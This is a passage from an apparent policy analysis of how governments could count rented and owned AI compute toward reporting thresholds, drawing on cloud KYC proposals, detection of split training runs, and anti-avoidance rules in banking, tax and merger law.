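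*Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) describes the usual structure. The article appeared in the March quarterly review of the Bank for International Settlements, but the views in it are the writers' own and not the bank's. A joint venture or special-purpose company buys or builds the data centre. Investors supply the equity, and the company borrows the rest from private lenders. The technology company that wants the compute typically takes a minority stake, commits to a long operating lease or to buying capacity for years ahead, and may guarantee some of the obligations. Its payments service the debt. The article calls this "shadow borrowing", because the commitments resemble debt but mostly stay off the technology company's balance sheet.

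Insurance Journal (2026) reports that bankers say special-purpose companies and joint ventures tied to chips or property are becoming the standard choice for AI data centres. It names Meta among the companies that have made such structures popular.

Leases now belong on the balance sheet, but a company can still keep much of the debt for a data centre off its own, partly by committing to only a short lease. Suppose a special-purpose company borrows to build a data centre with a 20-year life and leases it to a technology company for four years, with options to renew. The tenant records rent for the renewal periods only if it is reasonably certain to renew. Its balance sheet may therefore show four years of rent, while the special-purpose company carries the debt for the whole building. An agreement to buy capacity may count as a service and add no lease debt.

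These structures exist to raise money and limit financial risk, and nothing in the bank's description suggests that companies use them to hide compute from a government. But they would defeat a threshold based only on ownership, since a developer could use every chip in a data centre and own none. A reporting rule should require the special-purpose company to report the chips it holds and name the companies with rights to use them. The rule should then attribute the capacity to those users according to their contracts, regardless of their shareholdings. This information already exists, because lenders are unlikely to advance billions of dollars against a data centre without knowing who has agreed to pay for its capacity.

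### The January 2024 proposal for cloud providers

*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), issued on 29 January 2024, was the broadest US attempt to define rented compute. ("KYC" stands for "know your customer", the banking term for identity checks.) It would have required US cloud providers to verify the identities of their foreign customers and to report when foreign persons trained certain large AI models. A March 2025 copy in the AGORA database still listed it as a proposal, and no final rule appears to have followed. The Department based it on two executive orders, one of which, Order 14110, is no longer in force.

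Its definition of the service is still useful because it covers any product that provides processing, storage, networks or "other fundamental computing resources", including "complimentary or 'trial' offerings". It expressly includes managed services, where the provider does some of the configuration or maintenance. It also includes both whole machines reserved for one customer and machines shared among several. A provider could not take a rental outside the definition by giving it away or, up to a point, by doing more of the work itself.

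The definition requires that the customer be able to run software "that is not predefined". A customer who rents 10,000 H100s and installs its own training program meets this condition. If the customer only uploads data and the provider trains the model with its own software, the service is arguably outside the definition, despite the word "managed". Buying answers from a finished model is also outside it. A compute-reporting rule should leave this condition out, because a fully managed training run uses the same chips.

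The proposal also covers resellers, which buy cloud capacity and sell it on. It treats US resellers as providers. Foreign resellers would have had to run their own identity checks, and their US providers would have had to make sure they did.

The proposal treats intermediaries less consistently. According to *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* (Welch and Fist, 2024), the duty to report training applied to use "by, for, or on behalf of a foreign person", which would cover a US company renting chips for a foreign developer. But the identity rules exempted an account from everything else in the proposal once the provider had verified that the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons. A beneficial owner was an individual who held at least 25% of the customer or exercised substantial control over it. A US company with US owners could therefore rent compute for a foreign developer through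 an exempt account. Ownership information doesn't show who uses the compute, so the form needs a separate question about that.

The proposal would have given providers 15 days to report a training run, but it set no compute threshold. The only technical limit Welch and Fist found was a reference to models with "at least tens of billions of parameters", and the Department left the details to later rules. Welch and Fist suggested that providers start with billing records, since a customer with 20,000 H100s on a fast network is unlikely to be running an ordinary website. The proposal required no report when a US developer rented from a US provider, whatever the size of the training run.

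The product definition includes free services, but the proposal defines a "transaction" as a "transfer of value", so a provider that charged nothing might argue that no transaction took place. The better reading is that the compute is itself the value. A new rule should prevent this argument by stating that the duty applies whether or not anyone pays.

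## Adding up purchases split across accounts, companies, providers and months

A threshold that covers every payment and contract form can still miss a large buyer if it applies to each contract separately. An aggregation rule has to add up purchases made by related companies, under successive contracts and from several providers. Suppose the threshold is 18 million H100 chip-hours, roughly what $50 million bought in October 2026. The 90-day rental of 10,000 H100s takes 21.6 million chip-hours, so it exceeds the threshold under a single contract. If the developer divides it into three equal contracts, each covers 7.2 million chip-hours, well below the threshold.

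Purchases are easiest to add up when one company splits them across several accounts with one provider. The provider bills the same customer for all of them, so it only has to know who its customers are.

### Related companies

Suppose three companies each rent a third of the chips. A rule can link them by ownership, by control or by a common plan.

An ownership test links a company to any parent that owns at least a set share of it, usually half. BIS wrote such a test into its Affiliates Rule of September 2025, which concerns restricted customers, not compute. Organisations on BIS's Entity List need a licence to receive many US goods, but before the rule, this restriction did not extend to their legally separate subsidiaries. BIS explained in the Federal Register (2025) that listed companies could therefore escape the restrictions by setting up new foreign companies, which BIS had to keep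 finding and adding to the list. The rule automatically extends the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties own 50% or more, directly or indirectly, alone or together.

In BIS's example, Companies A and B are both on the list, and they own 35% and 15% of Company C. Together they own 50%, so the rule covers C. If C owns half of Company D, the rule covers D too. A and B's combined interest in D is only 25%, but BIS doesn't multiply the percentages along the chain.

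A compute rule could copy BIS's treatment of ownership chains, but not its method of adding stakes. BIS adds the stakes of A and B because both are on its list, whereas the shareholders of an ordinary AI company may have nothing in common except the investment. A compute rule should add stakes only when one group holds them, for example 30% directly and 25% through a subsidiary. A joint venture that two groups own equally would then count toward both groups' totals. This double counting does no harm when deciding who must report, but the authority should remove it before estimating national totals. The rule should also include domestic companies, which the Affiliates Rule leaves out.

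Any ownership test misses companies just below its threshold. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* points out that the Affiliates Rule doesn't automatically cover a company that listed parties control through board seats or management rights if they own less than half of it. BIS treats a large minority stake or shared directors only as a "red flag", a reason for the exporter to investigate. It chose 50% because exporters already applied that figure under the US Treasury's sanctions rules. It invited comments on whether to lower the figure, but companies could stay below a lower threshold too.

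A control test links a company to whoever can direct its decisions through a majority of votes, the right to appoint most of the board, or a contract. This would include a developer that holds 49% of the shares but appoints most of the directors. Control is harder to check than ownership, because a provider can often look up shareholdings but not a private agreement between shareholders. It seems best to link companies that meet either the ownership or the control test, and to require the customer to list its affiliates, since it knows which companies they are.

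An acting-in-concert test also links companies that have no ownership or control over one another but have agreed to obtain compute for a common purpose. The table shows how many chip-hours each test would add together if three companies rented 7.2 million each.

| How the companies are linked | Ownership | Ownership or control | Ownership, control or common plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer owns all three | 21.6 | 21.6 | 21.6 |
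| It owns two outright and 49% of the third, whose board it controls | 14.4 | 21.6 | 21.6 |
| It owns two, and the third is an independent partner helping to train the same model | 14.4 | 14.4 | 21.6 |

The common-plan test is also the most likely to link companies by mistake, because businesses and universities cooperate in many ways unrelated to a threshold. A drafter could limit the test to agreements, written or not, to use the compute on the same model. The test isn't needed if the partner is only renting on the developer's behalf, because the developer is then the beneficial user of all the chips.

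Sometimes outsiders can't tell who owns a company. Under the Affiliates Rule, an exporter that knows a listed party owns part of a company but can't determine how much must find out, obtain a licence or find an exception that applies. A reporting rule could be milder and have providers report purchases at a lower threshold when a customer won't identify its owners.

BIS applied the Affiliates Rule for only six weeks before suspending it on 10 November 2025, after a trade agreement with China. The suspension notice in the Federal Register (2025) provided for the rule to return automatically on 10 November 2026. On 9 November 2026, BIS extended the suspension through 10 January 2027, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *BIS Rule Requiring Expanded Diligence Further Postponed Until January 2027* (2026). The new date matches the end of the extended US-China trade truce. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not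 a Repeal* (2026) notes that BIS has neither withdrawn the rule nor changed its substance, so the rule will take effect again in January unless BIS acts.

The BIS version has therefore had little testing in practice, although the Treasury has used a similar rule for years. BIS estimated that suspending its rule for a year would avoid 245 licence applications. That small number leaves out most of the work, which is finding out who owns each foreign customer.

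### Successive contracts

Now suppose one company rents all 10,000 chips from one provider, but under three successive 30-day contracts. The total that counts toward the threshold depends on the period over which the rule adds up chip-hours and, for calendar periods, on when the rental starts. The table gives the largest total for each kind of period, in millions of chip-hours, assigning each chip-hour to the period in which the provider supplies it.

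| First day of the rental | One contract | Calendar quarter | Calendar year | Any 12 consecutive months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 October | 7.2 | 21.6 | 21.6 | 21.6 |
| 16 August | 7.2 | 11.0 | 21.6 | 21.6 |
| 1 November | 7.2 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 21.6 |

Under a calendar-quarter rule, the same rental can exceed the threshold if it starts on 1 October but not if it starts on 16 August. A customer could also take just under 18 million chip-hours every quarter without triggering a report. That makes almost 72 million in a year, enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation.

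A calendar year is better, but a buyer can still stay under the threshold by splitting a purchase across New Year, as was possible with the annual limit in the AI Diffusion Rule. A rolling 12-month period avoids this, and a provider can update the total each month by adding the latest month and dropping the oldest.

Even with a rolling total, a customer can keep a small enough rental indefinitely without having to report it. About 2,050 H100s running all year supply just under the reporting threshold of 18 million chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, they would perform about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP a year, two and a half times the European training threshold. The authority can accept this, lower the reporting threshold, or lengthen the period. Lengthening it to 18 months would reduce the largest permanent rental below the reporting threshold to about 1,370 H100s, but a larger number of ordinary customers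 would have to report.

Short contracts can also delay a report. If the customer signs each 30-day contract only when the previous one ends, the total passes 18 million at the third signature, after the customer has used two-thirds of the compute. Requiring a first notice at half the threshold would bring the report forward to the second signature. The provider's first report should list renewal options separately, like any other unexercised option.

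### Several providers

When a customer rents a third of the chips from each of three providers, each provider records 7.2 million chip-hours and cannot see the other two contracts. Separate exporters under the AI Diffusion Rule have the same problem.

The customer knows the total, so the simplest solution is to require the customer to report it. This works if the customer is honest and within the authority's reach. But the authority would have no way to notice a missing report, and the requirement may be hard to enforce against a foreign customer. The customer could instead declare its running total to each provider, but the provider couldn't check the figure.

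Another solution is for providers to report smaller amounts to a central register, which adds them up. The filing limit, the amount at which a provider must report, has to be well below the threshold. If it is 1.8 million chip-hours, a tenth of the threshold, all three providers in this example file, and their reports add up to 21.6 million. To keep every provider below the limit, the developer would have to split the rental among more than twelve providers. A lower limit makes splitting less practical but also covers more customers. At 1.8 million chip-hours, the register would include anyone who rented about 830 H100s for 90 days.

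### What a provider can record

The register would need only a few facts about each customer, and providers already have most of them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed using compute providers as intermediaries between AI developers and governments. It found that, at a minimum, providers have billing information and basic technical data about how customers use their hardware. From these, a provider could probably work out how much compute a job used and whether it was large-scale training. The provider would need access to the customer's code and data to find out what data the customer trained on or whether the customer tested the model.

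The table applies this to the 90-day rental. The levels come from Heim and colleagues, as summarised in a later paper by Seferis and Fist.

| Record | What it shows about the rental | Do providers have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Type and number of chips, hours | 21.6 million chip-hours, or at most 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP at 16 bits | Yes, to reserve the machines |
| Network speed, data sent and received, power | Whether the machines are working together, and roughly how hard | Yes, to monitor equipment |
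| Utilisation of each chip and its memory | At 40%, about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP | Some do |
| Code, data and training settings | What the customer is making | No |

The authority can check these records against one another. An H100 draws at most 700 watts, so 10,000 of them use no more than about 15 gigawatt-hours in 90 days. If the meter shows a small fraction of that, the chips were mostly idle. To decide whether the customer has passed a threshold set in chip-hours, the authority needs to know only the chips used, the hours and the customer's identity. Network and utilisation records help when it wants to know whether several jobs belong to one training run.

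Heim and colleagues also include companies that supply compute to themselves. An AI company with its own data centres has no outside customer to identify, so a register based only on sales would miss it.

### Detecting a divided training run

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, turn these records into a detection method. They extend the term "structuring" from purchases to AI workloads that a developer splits or modifies to avoid regulation. Their method rests on five assumptions:

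1. Fewer than ten cloud providers can run frontier training, meaning training of the most advanced models.
2. Providers can record the main technical facts about each job without compromising customers' privacy.
3. Providers can verify who their customers are.
4. Providers may share information about large jobs with one another or with a central authority.
5. Developers want to finish training within a reasonable time, at most about 18 months and usually about 100 days.

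Under the last assumption, Seferis and Fist count the method as effective if avoiding detection takes three years or more, because other developers will have moved ahead by then. They don't claim it would stop someone from training a frontier model in secret over many years. This assumption also affects the choice of a reporting period. If a developer spread the 21.6 million chip-hours evenly over 18 months, any 12 months would contain only 14.4 million, so a 12-month total would miss a run that Seferis and Fist consider feasible.

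The method first screens individual jobs on three measures: total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the network between machines. A job counts as training if it exceeds all three limits or if the customer declares it to be training. A job that exceeds one or two limits is "potentially training", and the rest are "non-training". For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, the suggested screening limit is 10^24, so that the screen can detect parts as small as a hundredth of the whole. At an H100's peak 16-bit speed, 10^24 operations take about 280,000 chip-hours, or 130 chips running for 90 days.

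The next step adds up the jobs that passed the screen. The method starts from one customer's identity and examines every period between the start of the customer's first job and the end of its last. It adds jobs that ran one after another, since a developer can stop training, save the partly trained model and continue in a new job. It then adds jobs that ran at the same time if they exchanged more than a set amount of data, because machines training one model together must share their updates. Finally, it combines the sequential and simultaneous jobs. If the total exceeds the legal threshold, or the average speed exceeds a separate limit, the authority inspects the customer.

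That speed limit may matter more than the total. Seferis and Fist would set it low enough that training a frontier model without exceeding it would take at least three or four years. For 10^26 operations over three years, the limit is about 1.06 × 10^18 operations per second, the peak speed of some 1,070 H100s. The 90-day rental can perform at most 7.7 × 10^25 operations, which is below 10^26, but it runs at over nine times the speed limit, so the method would select it for inspection. It would also select a customer that used 1,100 H100s for one day to answer questions, if the job had passed the screen. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because they expect few customers to be this large. In 2026, 1,100 H100s cost about $72,000 a day to rent, which many companies can afford, so the limit seems too low for inspections. It would be more reasonable as a limit for filing reports.

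The procedure also needs simplifying. As written, it requires checking every possible combination of jobs, and 30 jobs have more than a billion combinations. Adding up all the customer's jobs in the period gives the largest total with a single sum.

On disguised workloads, they argue that a customer can add misleading activity but can't reduce the compute, speed or network capacity that training needs.

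Seferis and Fist argue for all of this without testing it on real jobs, and they note that the public records of cloud workloads do not represent frontier training. Nobody yet knows how many innocent customers the method would select or how many divided runs it would miss. The method also takes the customer's identity as given, so if three related companies rent under their own names, it analyses each one separately unless someone has already established that they belong together. Technical detection therefore comes after the ownership and control tests and can't replace them.

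### Two assumptions against recent evidence

The assumption of fewer than ten capable providers was doubtful by 2025. A run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days takes about 29,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. In 2024, Heim and colleagues named nine of the largest cloud and data-centre companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and Alibaba. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave and Nebius have since joined them. CoreWeave reported more than 250,000 chips at the end of 2024. In September 2025, Nebius signed a five-year, $17.4 billion contract to supply Microsoft. At $2.74 per chip-hour, that would pay for about 145,000 H100s running continuously for five years. Some of the nine older companies may not rent out enough chips for a 10^26 FLOP run, but the number of capable providers is probably above ten.

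A developer that splits a run among several providers doesn't need any of them to be able to handle all of it. It could use 3,000 chips from each of ten companies, and many more companies can supply 3,000 chips than 29,000. Seferis and Fist say the exact number of providers isn't significant. That is true once there is a central register, since a computer can add fifty reports as easily as five. The number matters more if providers have to share information among themselves, and any provider that doesn't take part, perhaps because it is in another country, leaves that information incomplete.

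The assumption about data exchange is harder to judge. Suppose a developer trains the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example on 12.8 trillion tokens, using chips at several sites that exchange updates after every 16 million tokens, or 800,000 times in total. At 16 bits per parameter, each full update takes 800 gigabytes, so each site would send about 640 million gigabytes in 90 days, which no provider could overlook.

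Researchers have found ways to exchange updates much less often. Seferis and Fist cite experiments that cut communication by a factor of about 500, though only on models of up to one billion parameters and with four servers of eight chips each. With the same reduction, each site in the example would send about 1.3 million gigabytes, an average of 1.3 gigabits per second, which one ordinary 10-gigabit connection could carry. Seferis and Fist argue that even a thousandfold reduction leaves a great deal of traffic, which would occur at regular intervals, and that training jobs normally exchange no data with the outside. The provider would certainly measure the traffic, since cloud providers commonly charge for data that customers send out. But a large customer might also copy data between sites for ordinary reasons, so the amount of traffic alone is weak evidence that a training job is split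 across sites.

Distributed training has grown beyond those experiments. In November 2024, Prime Intellect, a US start-up, completed INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters trained on one trillion tokens by machines on several continents. The model was ten times the size of those in the earlier experiments, but training it took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of 10^26. In May 2025, the company released INTELLECT-2, trained by reinforcement learning on machines spread around the world. Reinforcement learning suits this arrangement because most of the machines only generate answers. They occasionally receive a new copy of the model and send back text, which is a small amount of data. As developers spend more of their compute on reinforcement learning, more of a frontier project could run at separate sites with modest traffic between them.

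This brings practice somewhat closer to the one failure case that Seferis and Fist identify, in which parallel jobs can train almost independently. Their example is a mixture-of-experts model whose parts are trained separately and then combined, which they say researchers had tried only at a much smaller scale. The problem would be worse if the jobs could also be small, such as 100 jobs each using a hundredth of the compute. They recommend that governments follow the research closely, and suggest that authorities may eventually need chips with a built-in way to prove what work they did.

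With a threshold on compute purchases, the authority doesn't have to prove that separate jobs form a single training run. It adds up all the chip-hours that one beneficial user obtains, even if the jobs run at different sites and never exchange data. Data traffic between jobs is still useful as evidence that customers with different names are working together.

### What a central register would need

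The register first needs a common identity for each customer. If one provider lists "Example AI Inc." and another lists a subsidiary with a different name, their reports won't match. Seferis and Fist suggest that providers report customer identifiers instead of legal names, to protect privacy. This works only if every provider uses the same identifier for the same customer, so somebody has to issue the identifiers and keep a list of the names they stand for. The list should also show each customer's parent company and affiliates, which the customer would supply and update.

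All providers would also have to report in the same unit, such as chip-hours adjusted for TPP, and for the same months. Otherwise, if a developer rented H100s from one company and newer chips from another, nobody could add the two figures.

Resold compute would be counted more than once unless the register tracked resale. Microsoft rents chips from neoclouds and may supply the same capacity to an AI developer. If the neocloud and Microsoft both report the same 10 million chip-hours, the register will show 20 million. Each provider should report whether its customer is the final user or a reseller, and the register should count the hours only toward the final user.

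The authority should run the register itself. Providers compete with one another, so sharing how much their customers bought would expose business secrets and could raise competition concerns. For the same reason, the authority should disclose very little from the register. It could notify the developer only that its total has passed the threshold and that a full report is due.

A national register still doesn't include contracts between foreign developers and foreign providers, and it may not include a domestic developer's rentals abroad. Heim and colleagues consider adoption by several countries essential, because AI work could otherwise move to places with less oversight. Until that happens, a country can require its own developers to report what they rent abroad, but it can't check those reports against the foreign providers' records.

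### Privacy and free speech in the United States

A US register would also have to survive constitutional challenges. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a student article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, examines challenges under the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches by the government, and the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. Lu concludes that, under both amendments, the government can probably require providers to report usage figures but probably cannot require them to open encrypted customer data.

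The main Fourth Amendment argument for reporting is the third-party doctrine, under which people generally lose constitutional protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the numbers a person dials are not protected, because the phone company records them for its own business. Lu reasons that the same should apply to the compute a customer buys and the usage logs the provider keeps.

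The contents of a customer's files are different, because the Supreme Court gave digital data greater protection in more recent cases about mobile phones. Its reason was that there is so much of this data and it reveals so much. Lu argues that customers who encrypt their data can reasonably expect it to stay private. Courts have not settled this question for cloud storage, and at least one leading scholar disagrees that encryption has this effect. The large providers also offer "confidential computing", which keeps data encrypted even while the chips process it, so the provider can't read it.

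Whether the law requires a provider to search also matters. The Fourth Amendment normally doesn't cover searches by private companies, but a company that searches mainly to help the government can become its agent. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), a federal appeals court distinguished a duty to report illegal images that Google already knew about from a duty to look for them. A duty to send in existing billing records is like the duty to report, while a duty to inspect customers' training data, which providers don't otherwise inspect, would be more like the duty to look.

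Under the First Amendment, courts usually allow the government to require commercial disclosures that are purely factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome. Under this test, Lu expects courts to allow mandatory reports of how much compute a customer used and when. Mandatory reports on whether the customer's model could be misused might fail, because they require the provider to make a judgement. Forcing a provider to write software that decrypts its customers' data would be even harder to justify. Lu considers this compelled speech, since US courts have treated some computer code as speech, but that argument is contested. The FBI's 2016 attempt to make Apple unlock an iPhone might have tested the argument, but the FBI got into the phone by other means before the courts decided.

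No court has ruled on a compute register, so these are predictions, but they support asking providers only for facts they already record, such as chip-hours, the payer's name and the amount of data that moved between two accounts. The authority should then decide whether the accounts belong together. The form shouldn't ask a provider whether a customer is "training a frontier model" or "acting in concert" with another company, because both are conclusions.

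## Anti-avoidance rules in banking, tax, merger and securities law

Regulators and courts dealt with split transactions long before AI chips were available to rent. In the United States, banks report large cash deposits, companies report large mergers and investors report large shareholdings, and in each field some people have arranged their transactions to stay below the threshold. People also arrange transactions to reduce their tax. Two kinds of rule address this behaviour. An automatic rule adds transactions together, or covers a certain kind of arrangement, whatever the reason for it. An intent-based rule applies only if somebody can show that the purpose was avoidance.

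### The $10,000 cash report

Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and its regulations, a US bank must file a report when a customer's cash transactions total more than $10,000 in a day. Investigators use the reports to trace money from drug sales, tax evasion and other crimes. The Treasury set the amount in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

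A customer with $20,000 in cash could once avoid the report by making several smaller deposits on the same day. The Treasury stopped this in 1987 with an aggregation rule. Under the wording in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), several cash transactions count as one if the bank "has knowledge that they are by or on behalf of any person" and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. Transactions at all of the bank's domestic branches are counted together. This was still the rule in August 2026, according to *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated edition of the regulations. A $6,000 deposit at one branch in the morning and a $5,000 deposit at another in the afternoon therefore count as one deposit of $11,000, whatever the customer's reason for splitting them. But $9,900 on Monday and another $9,900 on Tuesday remain two deposits, and neither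 leads to a report.

Banks disagree about how much the knowledge condition requires them to find out. GAO learned that some banks record who made every cash deposit, one does so starting at $500, and three large banks don't collect this information for transactions below $10,000. The condition is even harder to apply to companies with a common owner. Guidance from FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, builds on the case of a man with three incorporated businesses. Each had its own tax number and accounts, but he regularly used one company's money to pay the others' expenses. Common ownership alone doesn't require a bank to add companies' cash together, but the bank must do so when it knows that they don't operate independently.

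### Structuring and the proof of intent

The United States relies on criminal law to deal with cash transactions split across several days. Congress made structuring an offence in 1986, after several appeals courts had declined to treat it as one. The U.S. Code's *§ 5324. Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* covers anyone who divides a transaction "for the purpose of evading the reporting requirements". The penalty is up to five years in prison, or up to ten in aggravated cases, according to FindLaw's page of the same title.

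The U.S. Supreme Court did not clarify how much a defendant had to know until *Ratzlaf et ux. v. United States* (1994). Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000 from blackjack and arrived with $100,000 in cash. Casino staff told him that they would have to report any cash payment above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's check. They provided a limousine and an employee to take him to nearby banks, where he bought checks for $9,500 each. At some banks he and his wife tried to buy two checks, learned that this would lead to a report, and cancelled.

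A jury convicted Ratzlaf, but the Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four. The majority held that, because the statute punished only people who broke it "willfully", the government had to prove that he knew structuring itself was illegal, not just that he knew about the banks' duty to report and meant to avoid it. Justice Ginsburg wrote for the majority that people might divide their cash without being criminals. A shopkeeper might bring $9,500 to the bank twice a week to reduce the chance of a tax audit, and another depositor might fear that a report would attract burglars. Justice Blackmun replied for the dissenters that anyone who deliberately deprives the government of a report already knows that the law regulates these transactions. He also expected the decision to make most prosecutions difficult or impossible.

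Blackmun's prediction largely came true. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 2033. Structuring* records that prosecutors had to drop many pending cases because their investigators hadn't collected evidence of what defendants knew about the structuring law. People already convicted also petitioned the courts. Congress removed the word "willfully" from the offence that September. Prosecutors must now prove that the defendant divided the transactions, knew about the bank's reporting duty and intended to prevent the report.

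### Lawful money and unread reports

With a lower standard of proof, agents could take money from people who had done nothing else wrong. The best evidence is TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the inspector general who oversees the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The auditors took a random sample of investigations from 2012 to 2014 in which IRS agents had seized assets mainly for structuring. They could establish the source of the money in 278 cases. In 252 of these (91%), they found no sign that the money came from an illegal source or was connected with any other crime, except for tax violations in 21 cases. In the other 231 cases, the government kept $17.1 million, or about $74,000 per case.

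Most of the owners ran businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as shops, restaurants and petrol stations. Agents generally justified a seizure by the pattern of deposits and interviewed the owner afterwards. In 54 cases the owner gave a realistic explanation, and in 43 of those the auditors found no evidence that agents had considered it. Only one owner in the 252 cases pursued the matter to a judgment, and she won because the government had missed a filing deadline.

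These figures cover only the cases the IRS chose to pursue, so they don't show that 91% of all people who divide their cash earned it lawfully. They do show that treating a pattern just below a threshold as evidence of intent can lead to seizures of lawfully earned money. The IRS stopped most such seizures in October 2014, and civil seizure investigations for structuring fell from 241 in fiscal year 2012 to 22 in 2015. In 2019 Congress limited IRS structuring seizures to money from an illegal source or money divided to hide another crime.

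The volume of reports is a separate problem. Banks and other financial institutions filed about 167 million reports in the fiscal years 2014 to 2023, and investigators opened only 5.4% through FinCEN's main portal. Institutions filed another 20.5 million in the 2024 fiscal year, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025). An unopened report may still deter somebody or prove useful years later, and nearly all the law enforcement agencies that GAO surveyed considered the reports important. But $10,000 in 1972 was equivalent to about $72,880 in 2023, and GAO calculates that adjusting the threshold for inflation would have removed at least 90% of the reports each year since 2014.

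Exemptions have done little to reduce the number of reports. Banks may exempt some regular business customers, but large banks told GAO that an exemption takes more time, costs more and carries more legal risk than filing a report. An exemption from a compute-reporting rule may likewise save no work if it requires its own paperwork.

The one-day period also explains why the criminal offence matters so much. If banks added up cash over a month, two deposits of $9,900 on successive days would trigger a report without anyone asking why the customer made them. The Treasury has good reason not to require this, since ordinary shops would then exceed $10,000 all the time. This objection is much weaker for compute, where a customer needs 18 million chip-hours to reach the example threshold. A rolling total can therefore catch the kind of splitting that banking law leaves to prosecutors.

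### Economic substance and step transactions in tax

Tax law has few sharp thresholds of this kind, but its courts have the longest experience of disregarding the form of a deal. In 1928 Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held valuable shares in another company. If it had given her the shares directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. Instead, she set up a new company, had the shares transferred to it, received them when it dissolved, and reported the result as a corporate reorganisation. The new company existed for six days and did nothing else. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the Supreme Court accepted that she had followed the words of the statute but held that the transaction was not a real reorganisation.

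Congress put the doctrine that grew out of such cases into section 7701(o) of the tax code in 2010. Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction has economic substance only if it passes both parts of a test:

1. It changes the taxpayer's economic position in a meaningful way, apart from its effect on federal income tax.
2. The taxpayer has a substantial purpose for it, again apart from that tax.

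An expected profit counts in the taxpayer's favour only if it is substantial compared with the tax saving. If a scheme was expected to earn $1 million before tax and save $40 million in tax, the profit would probably not count. A taxpayer who fails the test owes a penalty of 20% of the underpaid tax, or 40% if the return didn't adequately disclose the transaction, and good faith is no defence.

The first part of the test doesn't require an inquiry into motive, and it applies easily to compute if "reporting" replaces "tax". If the developer has two subsidiaries sign for 5,000 H100s each, and the group gets the same chips on the same terms as under one contract, the split changes only whether anyone reports, so it fails. If the developer instead rents 5,000 chips for 180 days rather than 10,000 for 90, it will finish its model three months later. The delay is a real economic change, so the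 arrangement passes the first part even if the developer also likes the effect on its reporting.

Under the step-transaction doctrine, courts treat the steps of a deal as a single transaction if they meet any of three tests. The binding-commitment test is met if the parties were already bound to the later steps when they took the first. The end-result test is met if the parties planned the steps from the start as parts of one outcome. The mutual-interdependence test is met if the early steps would not have made sense without the later ones.

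The binding-commitment, end-result and interdependence tests can give different answers for the same facts. Suppose a developer rents 10,000 chips under three successive 30-day contracts and is free to leave after each, so there is no binding commitment. An internal plan for a 90-day training run would satisfy the end-result test, but an authority would need to obtain that plan. Interdependence is debatable, because a partly trained model has limited use but the developer could finish training it with another provider. Under a rolling 12-month count, the authority would add the three contracts together without having to resolve any of these questions.

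The economic substance test is also uncertain, because section 7701(o) leaves it to earlier case law to determine when the doctrine is relevant. Companies routinely choose between borrowing and issuing shares partly for tax reasons, and courts have traditionally respected that choice. Tax authorities can tolerate slow and uncertain answers because they can collect the tax years later, with interest. But an authority that wants early warning of a training run gains little from winning the dispute after the model has been released.

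### Devices to avoid a merger notice

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department before an acquisition above a certain size, and then wait while the agencies review it. The accompanying anti-avoidance rule, *§ 801.90 Transactions or devices for avoidance* (2010), is a single sentence in the Code of Federal Regulations. It covers transactions or devices "employed for the purpose of avoiding the obligation to comply". Officials must disregard them and apply the act to the substance of the deal.

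HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026), a law firm article, reviews the main cases. In the late 1980s, when the reporting threshold was $15 million, some investors who wanted to build up shares in a company without alerting it bought shares below the threshold and had an investment bank buy more. Either side could later require the bank's shares to pass to the investor. The investor and the bank were unrelated, so the ordinary rules didn't add their purchases together. The government argued that the bank had acted as the investor's agent, and obtained settlements in several cases. Donald Trump, then a property developer, paid $750,000 in one of them.

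Beazer, a British construction company, used the ownership rules instead. In 1987 it bought $14.8 million of shares in Koppers, an American company, and formed a partnership with two financial institutions to buy more. No partner held 50%, so the partnership had no parent under the rules, and it was too new to have a balance sheet that met a separate size test. So it could buy more than $15 million of Koppers shares without filing a notice. Beazer later acquired the institutions' shares on terms agreed in advance, and paid a $760,000 penalty in 1992. A compute rule that relied only on 50% ownership would have the same weakness, since three companies could rent compute through a joint venture in which none of them held 50%.

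In the largest case, Toshiba needed to be paid for its medical business before its financial year ended on 31 March 2016, which was too soon for the agencies to finish reviewing the sale to Canon. Canon paid $6.1 billion in March for one non-voting share and options over almost all the voting stock. Toshiba transferred the existing voting shares to a new company for a token payment. Canon then filed its notice, got clearance and exercised the options in December. The agencies argued that Canon had been the real owner since March, because it alone stood to gain or lose if the business changed in value. The two companies settled in 2019 for $2.5 million each, together less than 0.1% of the price.

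Canon did file a notice before it exercised the options, but FTC staff later explained that a device counts as avoidance even if it only delays the filing. In November 2025 the FTC warned the drug maker Novo Nordisk about a similar plan to pay $6 billion for a company before the agencies had cleared the deal, and Pfizer bought the company instead. For compute, the Canon case suggests that a reporting rule shouldn't always treat unexercised options as compute the customer hasn't yet obtained. An option is effectively a purchase if the customer has already paid nearly the whole price and needs to pay only a token sum to start using the chips.

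### How far Rule 801.90 reaches

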